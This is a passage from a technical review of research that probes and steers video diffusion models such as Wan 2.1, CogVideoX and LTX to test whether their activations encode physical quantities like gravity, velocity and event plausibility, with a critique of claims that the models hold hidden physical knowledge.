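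The moving decoy again provides some reassurance, because its mirrored height would predict gravity just as well. A more direct check would be to render clips with different gravity and launch the ball faster when gravity is stronger, so that it reaches the same height at the same moment in every clip. Height at that moment would then carry no information about gravity.

The ball's average height over the whole clip would give an R² of only about 0.32. Wan 2.1 (0.92), CogVideoX-1.5 (0.90) and Open-Sora 2.0 (0.61) all score well above that, so their activations contain information about the curved path beyond the ball's average height.

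### Quantities that combine size and speed

Momentum is mass times speed, and kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. In Wan 2.1, the object readout scored 0.93 for momentum and 0.89 for kinetic energy. These scores suggest that the model computes both products, but the readout could score almost as high if it did not.

If a layer encoded mass and speed perfectly but separately, a linear probe could only compute a weighted sum of them, not their product. Over the ranges in the rolling clips, the best such sum would still predict momentum with an R² of 0.92 and kinetic energy with 0.85. The high momentum score is therefore no evidence that the network represents momentum separately from mass and speed. The slightly higher score for energy could come from a nonlinear encoding of speed.

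In the collision clips, the correlation between total momentum and kinetic energy also makes the results harder to interpret. Both quantities correlate with total mass as well, at 0.71 and 0.73. Choosing the speeds so that large and small balls have the same range of momentum can remove some of this overlap. The other main targets are less ambiguous, because Kneifl and colleagues found no correlations among them within each scenario.

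The approach angle is the angle between the two balls' velocities before they meet. If the whole scene can have any orientation, no weighted sum of the balls' separate directions can predict this angle, so a layer could encode both directions perfectly and still score 0. The score of 0.54 in Wan 2.1 suggests that the model represents something about the relation between the balls. This may be the distance between them, because balls that approach more nearly head-on close the gap faster and so tend to start further apart.

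### A related test with random weights

Kneifl and colleagues compared activations with the input but not with a network with random weights. In *RigidBench*, Jain and Wu (2026) included this untrained baseline in a similar study of Wan 2.2, a later and smaller model with 5 billion weights. Their 5,000 clips show everyday objects that fall, bounce, roll and collide in photorealistic rooms. They averaged the activations over the tokens of one object at one time step, then fitted probes at 30 blocks and five noise levels.

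A linear probe recovered the object's position with an average R² of 0.709, compared with 0.388 for the same network with random weights. A small nonlinear probe scored 0.878 on the trained network and 0.769 on the untrained one. Training therefore made position much easier to read linearly, but the nonlinear probe could already recover much of it from the untrained network. Some of the difference between 0.92 and 0.27 for gravity in Wan 2.1 may likewise come from passing the input through a network, even one with random weights, rather than from training.

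Part of the position score may also come from recognising the room. The target was position in scene coordinates, and the same eight rooms appeared in training and test clips. If objects in one kitchen always land on the same counter, recognising the kitchen is enough to predict roughly where they are. Testing on rooms absent from the training clips would show how much this contributes to the score.

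The two studies report very different results for velocity. Jain and Wu got an R² of −1.497 from their best linear probe and 0.278 from their best nonlinear one. In the other study, the object readout in Wan 2.1 reached 0.95 for the changing speed of a ball in the collision clips. The studies used different models, scenes and camera angles, and Jain and Wu predicted velocity in three dimensions, while the other study predicted speed.

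The disagreement may also come from how Jain and Wu fitted their probes. A probe that finds nothing should score about 0, so a score of −1.497 suggests a poor fit and can't establish that Wan 2.2 doesn't encode velocity. Running ridge probes on both sets of clips, with the same model, would show whether the busier scenes or the fitting method caused the disagreement.

Jain and Wu also tested whether Wan 2.2 uses the directions that encode position. They removed these directions, about 34 of the 3,072 dimensions in a block, and measured how much the model's denoising loss rose. It rose by 0.602, compared with 0.023 when they removed directions with the same total variance and 0.012 when they removed random ones. The model therefore depends strongly on the position directions, although these may also carry information about the room.

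### New floors, shapes, viewpoints and numbers of balls

A probe fitted on scenes that all show the same wooden floor could rely on details of that floor. Kneifl and colleagues tested this by applying probes to new rendered scenes that each differed from the original in one respect. They replaced the floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a rolling can, or the view from above with an oblique view from the side. For the collision probes, they increased the number of balls from two to five.

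The object probes seemed to transfer poorly when applied unchanged. The median R² was 0.16, and 26 of the 57 scores were below zero. Yet the median correlation between predicted and true values was 0.896, so the probes usually ordered the clips well but got the scale wrong. For example, adding 5 cm per second to otherwise perfect readings of rolling speed would keep the correlation at 1 but lower R² to −2.7.

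The researchers therefore recalibrated each probe with ten labelled clips from the new scene. They kept its weights w and fitted only two numbers, a gain a and an offset b:

q̂ = a(w·h) + b

Recalibration can change the probe's units but not the direction it reads in the activations h. The highest R² it can reach is the square of the correlation between the probe's output and the true value. For rolling speed in Wan 2.1, the unchanged probe had an R² of −2.27 on the can, although its correlation was 0.97. Recalibration raised the R² to 0.94.

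The table shows the median R² over the measured quantities after recalibration.

| New scene | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard floor | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Can instead of ball | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Oblique side view | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Five balls instead of two | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Across all the changes, the median probe score was 0.876 for Wan 2.1 and 0.905 for CogVideoX-1.5, compared with 0.981 and 0.977 within the original scenes. Open-Sora 2.0 fell from 0.842 to 0.295. New probes fitted on its activations from the new scenes had median scores between 0.70 and 0.98, so the activations were still informative, but Open-Sora 2.0 seems to encode motion along a different direction when the floor or the view changes. All three models scored high within one scene, which hid this difference between them.

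The change of view was also hard for Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX-1.5. In CogVideoX-1.5, the recalibrated score for one component of the rolling direction stayed at 0.91, while the other fell to 0.45. An oblique camera makes movement towards or away from it look shorter, so a probe would make this kind of error if it partly read movement across the picture instead of the movement across the floor that the labels describe. Recalibrating with two numbers can't correct a distortion that depends on direction.

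The probes on the whole-clip average transferred well only from the ball to the can, with a median of 0.773. After the other three changes, their medians were between −0.006 and 0.095. Replacing the floor alters nearly every token in that average, while a disk around the ball contains much less of the floor. Reading near the object is therefore useful for more than raising the score in the original scene.

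These results support applying a probe trained on rendered clips to other rendered clips. To apply it to natural video, a researcher would also have to locate the object, whose position the simulator supplied here, and recalibrate the probe using ten clips with known values from the new setting. Without that recalibration, the probe may still rank filmed balls by speed, but it can't be trusted to give their speeds in metres per second.

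### Pushing a ball to the right

To test whether the models use the information the probes decode, Kneifl and colleagues tried to reverse the direction of a generated ball. They gave each model a neutral prompt describing a purple ball that rolls out of the left or right edge of the picture, and selected 52 random seeds for which the ball rolled left without intervention. Because the seed was fixed, any ball that then rolled right did so because of the intervention.

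The averages over tokens that worked so well for reading were unsuitable here. For steering, the researchers fitted a probe with a separate weight vector for every token. During the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, they rotated each token's activations h part of the way towards its own vector d, at one block:

h ← [sin((1 − α)φ) / sin φ] h + [sin(αφ) / sin φ] d

Here φ is the angle between h and d, after scaling both to length 1. With α = 0, h stays the same, and with α = 1, it takes on the direction of d. The experiments used an α of 0.25 or 0.275. An image-recognition network then tracked the ball, and an automatic rule classified its motion as left, right or unclear.

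| Change made to the generation | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to the right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt says "right edge" | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push to the left | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the shares of balls that rolled right. The push did better than the prompt in all three models, by a wide margin in CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. In Wan 2.1, the 15-point difference is too small to be certain with 52 seeds. Three of the non-zero rates, including the 45%, don't match a whole number of balls out of 52, so the exact counts are unclear.

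The control, a push to the left, turned no ball to the right, but it damaged many clips. The balls were already rolling left, yet only 77% of them in Wan 2.1, 50% in CogVideoX-1.5 and 33% in Open-Sora 2.0 still clearly did so after the push. The rest had unclear motion. A push of equal strength in a random direction would be a useful further control, because it would show how often such damage alone makes a ball roll right.

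The result shows that changing the activations can change the motion in a chosen direction. The steering vectors came from a different probe than the object probes, so the result doesn't show that the models use the representation that the object probes read. A probe with separate weights for each place and time can recognise that a ball is rolling right because the ball is in the right half of the picture late in the clip, without any representation of velocity.

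When a probe fitted by ridge regression has more weights than training clips, its weight vector is a weighted sum of the clips' activations. A probe for direction broadly adds the activations from balls rolling right and subtracts those from balls rolling left. Pushing the model's activations towards this vector may therefore amount to blending in a ball at the positions where a ball rolling right would be. Steering a ball that starts far from those in the training clips would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a fixed pattern of positions would not match its path.

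### Why speed and gravity could not be steered

Direction was the simplest property for which the researchers found a usable steering vector. For other quantities, the probes with separate weights for each token did not work with so few clips. The probes on averaged activations predicted those quantities well but could not steer the models. Weak steering changed almost nothing, and stronger steering ruined the picture before it changed the ball's motion.

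A likely reason is that an averaged vector contains no information about where to apply it. The researchers added it to every token, although the ball occupied only a few. In one comparison, averaging the token-by-token vectors preserved only about 3% of their strength. Scaling up the averaged vector to compensate mainly altered the background, causing smears or making the whole picture drift.

Kneifl and colleagues suggest that unusually large activations at certain tokens may add to the problem. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) reports that one unit in a small version of Wan 2.1 peaks at 59 times its average. Changing that unit affected the quality of the generated video, while changing an ordinary unit had almost no effect. The result also depended on which tokens the intervention changed, so a push applied equally to all tokens may disturb parts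 of the network that have little to do with the ball.

Pushing only the tokens around the ball might work better, but the ball's future path isn't known while the model is still generating it. The token-by-token probes also have too few examples, which rendering more clips would help fix. This may be the easier place to start, since the simulator can produce more clips with little effort.

### States without laws

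Kneifl and colleagues conclude from the good probing scores at high noise that the models determine motion before detailed appearance. The steering results are better evidence for this, because a change in the first quarter of generation could redirect the ball. In the probing experiments, the network only had to recover rendered motion that was already present under the noise, but a model generating its own clip has no finished motion to recover.

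All the scenes contain a few rigid objects, with no clutter, deformation or friction to slow them. Kneifl and colleagues propose extending the method to material properties that affect how objects move but may not be visible in a still picture. Suitable clips already exist for some of these properties. *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (2025) describes 10,000 training clips made with Genesis and 100 filmed test clips for each of elasticity, viscosity and friction.

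The probes also measure the state of a scene, such as a ball's speed at one moment, but not whether the model applies a law that connects one state to the next. In the collision clips, the network receives the motion both before and after the impact, so it can encode both without predicting the rebound. A generator could also encode a slow ball's speed correctly in the frames it receives and still speed the ball up in the frames it generates, as the models trained on simulated balls did. To test for a law, a researcher could change the encoded speed of one ball before an impact and check whether the generated rebound changes by the amount that conservation of momentum requires.

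## Whether video generators know physics that their output does not show

A video generator that speeds up a slow ball, as the models of Kang and colleagues did, may still represent the correct physics internally. Esmati and colleagues argue that large video generators "know more than they show". They ran three generators on existing clips of possible and impossible events. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of clip more accurately from the generators' activations than from those of encoders such as V-JEPA 2.

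### Running the sampler backwards

To get activations for a clip that the model had not generated, Kneifl and colleagues added random noise to the compressed clip. Esmati and colleagues object that a deterministic sampler follows one path from a particular noise pattern to each clean clip, and a clip with arbitrary noise added usually lies off that path. They therefore run the sampler in reverse to recover the path.

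The generators learn a velocity v(z, t), the direction and rate at which the compressed clip z should change at time t. At t = 0, z is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is a clean clip. To generate a clip, the sampler takes many small steps of size Δ:

z(t + Δ) = z(t) + Δ · v(z(t), t)

To go back, Esmati and colleagues start from a clean clip and compute

z(t − Δ) = z(t) − Δ · v(z(t), t)

An exact reversal would need the velocity at the earlier point, which the calculation hasn't reached yet, so Esmati and colleagues use the velocity at the current point instead. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to the step size. Suppose the velocity always equals z, and z is 1 halfway through sampling. Fifty steps of 0.01 forwards and fifty back return z to 0.995, while ten steps of 0.05 each way return it to 0.975. They normally use 100 steps for the whole path. When they sample forwards again from the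 recovered noise, they get the original clip back with minor artefacts.

### Possible and impossible clips

The three generators are Wan-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, whose names give their size in billions of weights. Esmati and colleagues recorded the activations halfway along the path, averaged them over all tokens, and trained a separate linear probe for each block. The clips came from the IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks, with 60% used for training and 40% for testing. The probes' accuracy, averaged over all blocks and both benchmarks, was 81.27% for Wan-1.3B and 71.36% for the Large version of V-JEPA 2. A probe on the compressed latent, before the transformer had processed it, scored 50%, which is chance. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the transformer constructs the signal while it removes noise.

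Averaging accuracy over blocks favours networks in which plausibility can be decoded from early blocks. Joseph and colleagues found V-JEPA 2 at chance in roughly the first third of its layers. If its accuracy is 50% there, an average of 82% in the remaining layers would give an overall average of 71%. Wan-1.3B's best single block reached 88.9%, and Joseph and colleagues measured 85% to 95% on IntPhys in the layers after V-JEPA 2's accuracy rose. Comparing the best layers might therefore show little or no advantage for the generators.

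The 81.27% combines results on InfLevel's filmed clips and IntPhys's rendered ones. On both benchmarks, the generators equalled or beat all four encoders tested when the probe had to pick the impossible clip from a matched pair, which suggests that the result isn't limited to rendered scenes. However, InfLevel's gravity and solidity tests introduce the objects separately, and unless the frames the model receives include that introduction, a probe that succeeds on these tests must be relying on some other difference between the clips.

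All the networks did much worse on IntPhys 2, which is also rendered but has photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and more occlusion. Their accuracy ranged from about 55% to 68%, and the generators did about as well as the encoders. So how a benchmark stages its events can matter more than whether its clips are filmed or rendered.

Esmati and colleagues found that on the first two benchmarks, accuracy fell as the generators' layers got wider, from 1,536 numbers per token in Wan-1.3B to 2,048 in LTX-2B. They tentatively suggest that a narrow network has less room for texture and so mainly encodes the coarse structure of events. A narrower layer also gives the probe fewer weights to overfit the 216 IntPhys training clips. On IntPhys 2, however, LTX-2B did best of the three, despite being the widest.

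### Initial position and velocity

Impossible events test only a yes-or-no judgement, so Esmati and colleagues also used the flying balls from Kang and colleagues' simulator. Linear probes on the best block recovered the ball's initial position with an R² of at least 0.99 in all three generators. For initial velocity, the R² was 0.88 in Wan-1.3B and at least 0.99 in the other two. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE did about as well.

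Without an input baseline, these scores don't show what the transformer contributes. Kneifl and colleagues could predict a rolling ball's speed from the noisy compressed clip alone, with an R² of about 0.8. The scores also don't test prediction, because the model receives the whole motion, as in Kneifl and colleagues' collision clips.

### Twenty steps instead of a hundred

When Esmati and colleagues reduced the number of backward steps for Wan-1.3B from 100 to 20, accuracy on plausibility fell from 82% to 57%, although the recovered noise still reproduced the clip with only a mild loss of quality. Using 40 steps restored most of the lost accuracy. Heun's method, which calculates each step more accurately, restored part of it at 20 steps. They infer that the physical signal lies in the exact path rather than in its end points.

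But other studies have decoded physics without following the path. Kneifl and colleagues read gravity from clips with noise added directly. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) found similar cues to physics in CogVideoX-2B by the same method in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, which Esmati and colleagues cite. A simpler explanation may be that the coarse steps fail because their errors add up to a latent unlike the mixtures of clip and noise on which the model trained. Probing Wan-1.3B on the same IntPhys clips with directly added noise would help to decide between the two explanations, because the exact path couldn't be essential if accuracy stayed near 82%.

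### Readable layers and sensitive layers

Probes detect plausibility best at block 22 of 30 in Wan-1.3B, block 21 of 30 in CogVideoX-2B and block 17 of 28 in LTX-2B. To find out which blocks matter for generation, Esmati and colleagues added random noise to one block's output at every step while the model generated a clip. They then ran the new clip backwards and measured how far the probes' output moved towards "impossible".

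The blocks most sensitive to disturbance differed from those where physical structure was easiest to read. In Wan-1.3B, disturbing blocks 0 to 8 had the largest effect, with a peak around blocks 3 to 5. CogVideoX-2B was also most sensitive in its first few blocks, and LTX-2B was most sensitive at both ends. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the models establish physical structure early and that it becomes easiest to read later.

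The high sensitivity of early blocks may have little to do with physics, because noise added there passes through every later block and can spoil the whole picture. The probes were trained on clean benchmark clips, so they may also respond to a damaged picture as they do to an impossible event. Measuring how much the same noise changes an object's colour would show whether early blocks are especially important for physics or for image generation in general.

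### Why another comparison ranks the generator last

Results from Punzo and colleagues appear to contradict the ranking. They compared the larger LTX-Video model (13 billion weights) to encoders on IntPhys 2 and on Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), the set of nearly identical clips, most of them filmed. Besides linear probes, they used an attentive probe, a small attention network that receives every token's activations instead of their average. The table gives the percentages of IntPhys 2 scenes and MVP pairs judged correctly at the best layer. Guessing would give about 17% and 25%, respectively.

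| Network | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

With attentive probes, V-JEPA did best on MVP and VideoMAE did best on IntPhys 2, while LTX-Video came last on both. With linear probes, LTX-Video had the highest score on MVP and was within two points of the best on IntPhys 2. The results of the two studies therefore broadly agree where they used the same kind of readout. Much of the disagreement comes from the additional information that the attentive probe could extract from the encoders.

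One interpretation is that the encoders hold more information about physics, arranged across space and time in a way that averaging destroys. Another is that their activations make it easier for the attentive probe to work out the answer itself. When Punzo and colleagues retrained this probe with random labels, its scores fell towards chance. This rules out memorisation as the reason for its high scores, but the probe could still be computing plausibility from any detailed description of the clip. They didn't test the probe on pixels or on the compressed latent, which would have shown how much it can do on its own.

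Other differences make the studies hard to compare directly. Punzo and colleagues gave every network 16 frames, whereas Esmati and colleagues gave 97 to LTX-2B. They also used versions of LTX-Video distilled to generate a clip in very few steps, and distillation may change what the layers encode at a given noise level. The ranking of the encoders is also uncertain, because the IntPhys 2 test contained only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 11.8 points.

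### The model's own estimate

Ghorbani, in a single-author preprint, objects to inferring that a model has hidden knowledge because a probe can read it from the activations. At every denoising step, a diffusion model in effect estimates the finished sample. For a model trained on straight paths from noise to clip, this estimate is z + (1 − t)v, or the current latent plus half the velocity at the midpoint. The model computes v from the activations that researchers probe, so those activations and the noisy input together must contain at least as much information as the estimate. If a probe does better on the activations than on the estimate, the information may just be easier to read there.

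To show that a model hides something, a researcher would have to find information in the activations that an equally good readout can't get from the estimate. Ghorbani measures this as

gain = R²(estimate and layer together) − R²(estimate alone)

Each readout can be linear or a small neural network, and Ghorbani tunes both the same way on prompts kept out of training. The combined readout can also ignore the layer, so the extra inputs can't lower its score just by making it harder to fit.

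Ghorbani applied this test to generators of human movement, which turn a sentence into the positions of a body's joints. A program can calculate the physics of such a movement exactly, without tracking objects in pixels. Ghorbani tested two versions of MDM, with 50 and 1,000 denoising steps, and MotionDiffuse.

One target was balance. It depends on the point

centre of mass + velocity / √(g/h)

where g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height of the centre of mass. If the centre of mass is 1 m high and moves at 1 m/s, this point lies 32 cm ahead of it. The balance margin is the distance from the point to the edge of the area supported by the feet. The other main targets were whether the body is in flight and how fast it falls during a jump, which Ghorbani obtained by fitting a parabola to its height.

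The table shows the results for the 50-step version after a fifth of the denoising steps. For flight, the score is instead the probability that a readout ranks a frame in flight above one on the ground.

| Readout | Balance, R² | Flight | Fall rate of jumps, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value calculated from the estimate | 0.784 | 0.876 | 0.152 |
| Linear probe on a layer | 0.850 | 0.977 | 0.374 |
| Tuned readout of the estimate | 0.889 | 0.976 | 0.351 |
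| Tuned readout of a layer | 0.863 | 0.971 | 0.427 |
| Tuned readout of both | 0.889 | 0.972 | 0.428 |

With equally tuned readouts, the layer has no advantage for balance or flight, although the first two rows alone would suggest that it holds hidden information about all three quantities. Adding a layer to the estimate raised R² by at most 0.01 for these two quantities in all three models. To check that the test could detect such a small gain, Ghorbani added an artificial signal to the layer, sized to raise the R² for balance by 0.005. The readout detected the signal, and R² rose by 0.013.

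The fall rate is the exception. Adding the layer raised R² by about 0.08 in both versions of MDM, and by up to 0.11 when Ghorbani fitted the readouts again. The gain remained when the prompt text was added to the readout, so the layer wasn't just supplying information about the prompt. By 60% of the denoising steps the gain had dropped below 0.02, because the estimate alone now predicted the fall rate almost as well. In MotionDiffuse the gain was only 0.025, and it disappeared in one refit. For part of the denoising process, MDM's layers therefore contain usable information about a jump that its estimate doesn't yet show.

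These are small models with eight layers, and none of them produces pictures, so the results can't settle what happens in Wan. The test found no gain, but a stronger readout than those tried might still extract more from the layers. The test does show that an advantage over a simple baseline can disappear when the baseline is built as carefully as the probe.

### Plausibility in the compressed latent

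Esmati and colleagues conclude that the transformer constructs the signal because a probe of the compressed latent scored at chance. Ghorbani's one experiment on video examines that score. Their public code doesn't include the latent baseline, so Ghorbani reproduced it by averaging the latent in the same way that their transformer probes averaged over all tokens. On IntPhys clips compressed by Wan 2.1's autoencoder, accuracy was again at chance. Other linear readouts that kept the order of the frames also scored at chance, and keeping a coarse grid of positions raised accuracy by only a few points.

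Ghorbani then calculated how much each cell of a 4-by-4 grid changed from one frame to the next and discarded the sign. A linear readout of these absolute changes picked the impossible clip from a pair 78% of the time. Adding the original grid values raised this to 80%, while shuffled labels gave 50% on average.

The sign matters for the same reason as with the light and dark balls on a grey background. A vanishing object can leave its place lighter or darker, and a weighted sum treats these as opposite changes unless the sign is removed. The readout still needed information about where and when the changes occurred, because impossible clips didn't contain noticeably more change overall.

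The compressed latent therefore contains information about plausibility. It has to, because the activations in Esmati and colleagues' backward runs depend only on the clean latent and the prompt. But the transformer may well make that information much easier to read. When judging single clips, the combined readout of the latent was right only 62% of the time, compared with the 81% that Esmati and colleagues report for Wan-1.3B over two benchmarks.

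### Five checks for claims of hidden knowledge

From these experiments Ghorbani derives five checks for probing studies.

1. Read the model's own estimate with the same kinds of readout as the activations, tuned in the same way, and report what every layer adds to it. An artificial signal should confirm that the test can detect a gain.
2. Compare samples that share a prompt or a scene, so that recognising the prompt can't produce the score, and repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data. With 25 training prompts, the balance value calculated directly from MDM's estimate beat every trained readout, but with 50 it no longer did.
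3. Before concluding that the input lacks a property, try simple fixed transformations of it, such as the absolute change between frames.
4. Find out what makes a target vary. In Ghorbani's main data, a score for gravity mostly reflected whether a body floated or fell, not how fast it fell.
5. Before using a probe to abandon bad samples early, compare it with scoring a preview of the finished sample, and calculate what a perfect detector would save. For floating bodies in MDM, perfect detection would have saved only 7% to 23% of the computation.

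Esmati and colleagues meet part of the second check because they also scored matched pairs, but they didn't read the model's own estimate. Kneifl and colleagues didn't read it either, and they used linear probes to measure the large gap between activations and input for gravity. The curve in a ball's path depends on how its displacement changes from frame to frame, so a readout that first locates the ball and then compares successive frames might close some of that gap.

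### How much of the claim survives

Punzo and colleagues confirmed with a different LTX model and other clips that a linear probe can read plausibility from video generators, so that finding is well supported. The conclusion that the input lacks this signal doesn't hold on IntPhys. Nobody has reported the same test on InfLevel's filmed clips, but the layers can't contain more information than the clean latent and prompt there either.

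The claim that this knowledge is missing from the models' output has the least support. Esmati and colleagues probed existing clips, and sampling forwards from the recovered noise reproduces those clips, so if a clip shows an object vanishing, the output does too. Their evidence that generators violate physics comes from other studies, which used different clips. To show that a model contains the right answer while producing the wrong one, they would have to probe it while it generates a clip that violates physics.

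The models trained on simulated balls are suitable for testing this. When such a model speeds up a slow ball, a researcher knows the correct speed and can measure the wrong speed in the generated video. Suppose the activations still contained the correct speed late in generation, but a tuned readout of the model's estimate of the video found only the wrong one. The model would then, in a meaningful sense, know more than it shows. The baseline would have to include the given frames, because they also show the correct speed.

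Even then, the later layers might not use the information. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) tested this in small networks whose simulator could be edited. One network learned to predict one-dimensional pictures of two moving discs. Probes decoded the discs' state well, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions failed to move a disc to the position a simulator would give it. Interventions using a separately trained map from the simulator's state to the activations succeeded. A probe that decodes well may therefore give the wrong direction for an intervention, and if that intervention fails, researchers may still be able to control the model from the simulator's state.

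### How a generated basketball stops in mid-air

*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied failures during generation. The researchers prompted the 1.3-billion-weight version of Wan 2.1 for a basketball that falls onto a wooden floor and bounces. Depending on the random seed, the ball might bounce properly, bounce in mid-air, float or freeze.

Researchers tracked the attention between the word "basketball" and each part of the video. At first, each frame has several candidate regions for the ball. Within about five of the 50 denoising steps, usually only one region remains in every frame, and the ball's path is then largely fixed. Removing a small group of attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) made this path collapse. Removing other heads that showed the path just as clearly hardly changed it, so showing the path does not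 prove that a head helps produce it.

Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the attention between frames. The model marks each token's position by rotating its activations through an angle that grows with the position. This tends to weaken attention between distant places, so a region attends mainly to the same place in other frames. In one failed clip, a low region of frame 14 scored highest at the second denoising step on a measure of agreement between frames. By the third step, the ball's position in frame 10 was nearly fixed at a higher point, which shifted frame 14 towards a region near that point. That region then scored 0.33, against 0.21 for the low one, and in the finished clip the ball stopped in the air.

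This comes closer than the backward runs to a model losing a correct answer, because the plausible position was briefly ahead. But the lead was still switching between candidates at that stage, so a one-step lead is weak evidence that the model had identified the right position. The model's estimate at the second step might also have shown the ball in both places, in which case the plausible position would have been visible there and not only in the activations.

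To reduce the influence of nearby positions, Li and colleagues decreased the rotation angles for height and width during the first five steps. On 343 prompts from the VideoPhy benchmark, the share of clips that followed physical common sense rose from 29.45% to 39.94%. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 35.57%, and combining it with the smaller angles gave 41.98%. The improvement supports their explanation, but rewriting the prompts in more detail raised the share more, to 44.31%, without changing the model.

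## The same scenes rendered and filmed

Most comparisons between rendered and filmed clips involve different events. InfLevel tests solidity, for example, and IntPhys doesn't, so a gap between their scores may come from the events rather than from filming. To isolate the effect of filming, researchers have to render and film the same scene.

### A robot arm in three versions

Gondal, Wuthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, built a closed box in which a robotic arm holds a 3D-printed object in front of three cameras. They controlled seven factors: six object colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours, and 40 angles for each of the arm's two joints. They photographed all 1,036,800 combinations, so every photograph has known generative parameters, as a rendering does.

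They then rendered the same combinations twice. One version uses the rig's design files and careful lighting, and a person can hardly tell it from the photographs. The other is deliberately crude. The photographs and both rendered versions form the dataset MPI3D.

They trained 90 variational autoencoders on each version, using the six methods that Locatello and colleagues had compared, with five settings per method and three random starts per setting. They also tested the encoders trained on renderings with photographs. To score an encoder, they measured how much more information its most informative unit held about each factor than the second most informative unit did. All six methods scored much worse when encoders trained on renderings were tested on photographs than when the training and test pictures came from the same version.

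The scores on MPI3D must have fallen because single units stopped following single factors on photographs. An error in scale or offset, like the one Kneifl and colleagues corrected by recalibrating their probes, would not have lowered the scores, because stretching or shifting a unit's values doesn't change how much information they contain.

*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning (2020)* reports transfer in both directions for its own method, DEAR, and for one of the six older methods, TCVAE. The score is the share of cases in which the encoder's units correctly identify the factor a batch of pictures has in common. Guessing among seven factors would give about 0.14.

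| Trained on | Tested on | DEAR | TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic renderings | Realistic renderings | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Realistic renderings | Photographs | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Photographs | Realistic renderings | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The photographs were no harder to learn from than the renderings, and encoders trained on photographs also failed on renderings. The failures therefore come from the mismatch between the versions. People barely notice this mismatch, so how realistic a rendering looks is a poor guide to whether a network will process it like a photograph.

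Training settings carried over better from renderings to photographs. Gondal and colleagues took the method and settings that did best on renderings and compared them with a random choice on photographs. The selected combination did better 72% of the time when it was chosen on the realistic renderings and 78% when it was chosen on the crude ones, where chance would be 50%. In a similar test by Locatello and colleagues, with datasets that show different things, the figure was only 59%. Having the same objects and factors in both versions may therefore matter more than realism. With only 30 combinations of method and settings, the six-point difference is too small to show that the crude renderings are the better guide.

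*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi et al., 2020) followed with simulated and real images of a robot. Both of these older studies used small encoders for still images, so their results don't cover velocity or other dynamic parameters. The comparisons from 2026 use large pretrained models and examine their answers or the clips they generate.

### A piece of cardboard on a string

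*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests three laws of mechanics with 81 short clips. Only the centre-of-mass test has both filmed and simulated clips, with 20 filmed and 20 from a two-dimensional physics engine. An irregular piece of cardboard hangs from a string. Models that take a picture and a question answer four-option multiple-choice questions about where the string is attached relative to the object's centre and which way the object will turn when released.

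| Model | Filmed | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 35.0% |
| o4-mini | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok-4 | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 35.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.5% | 40.0% |

The first five models are closed, meaning their weights aren't public, and all five did worse on the simulated clips. Three open models did slightly better on them. A fourth, DeepSeek-R1, gained 12.5 points, but the paper gives its score on filmed clips as 25% in one table and 48% in another.

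The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 questions per version, so a gap between the versions has a standard error of about 10 points. The drops for GPT-5 and o4-mini are too large to be chance. The other three closed models also dropped, though each of those drops could be due to chance on its own. The gains of the open models in the table amount to one to three questions. Mak and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that closed models learned from web pictures that look more like a real tabletop than like a stylised rendering.

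Seven video generators received the first frame of each clip and a description. A segmentation program outlined the object in the generated clip. The overlap score was the area shared by this outline and the true object, divided by the total area the two covered. Six of the seven generators scored higher on simulated clips than on filmed ones. The exception was Sora 2, which scored 0.08 on simulated clips and 0.16 on filmed ones.

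The generators did poorly on both versions, so "better on simulation" here means only that they missed by less. The best overlap score in either version was 0.18, from Wan 2.2 on simulated clips. Two identical shapes with that score would share only 31% of their area.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks require different things. A model choosing among four answers can use anything familiar in the picture, and photographs contain more that is familiar. A generator has to put an outline in the right place, which is easier with a plain shape on a plain background. Plain pictures are also easier for the segmentation program, so part of the generators' advantage on them may come from how the outlines are measured.

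### Re-enacted falls and collisions

In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) rendered 2,025 photorealistic clips in which an object rolls off an edge, hits another object, or passes behind one. They varied the room, object, colour and camera position separately. They also rendered each case with three values of one physical parameter, such as the elasticity of a falling ball, because the first frame doesn't show how high a ball will bounce. A generated clip gets credit for matching any of the three outcomes. It counts as a success only if it passes thresholds for background, motion, appearance, shape and physical plausibility, and no object vanishes.

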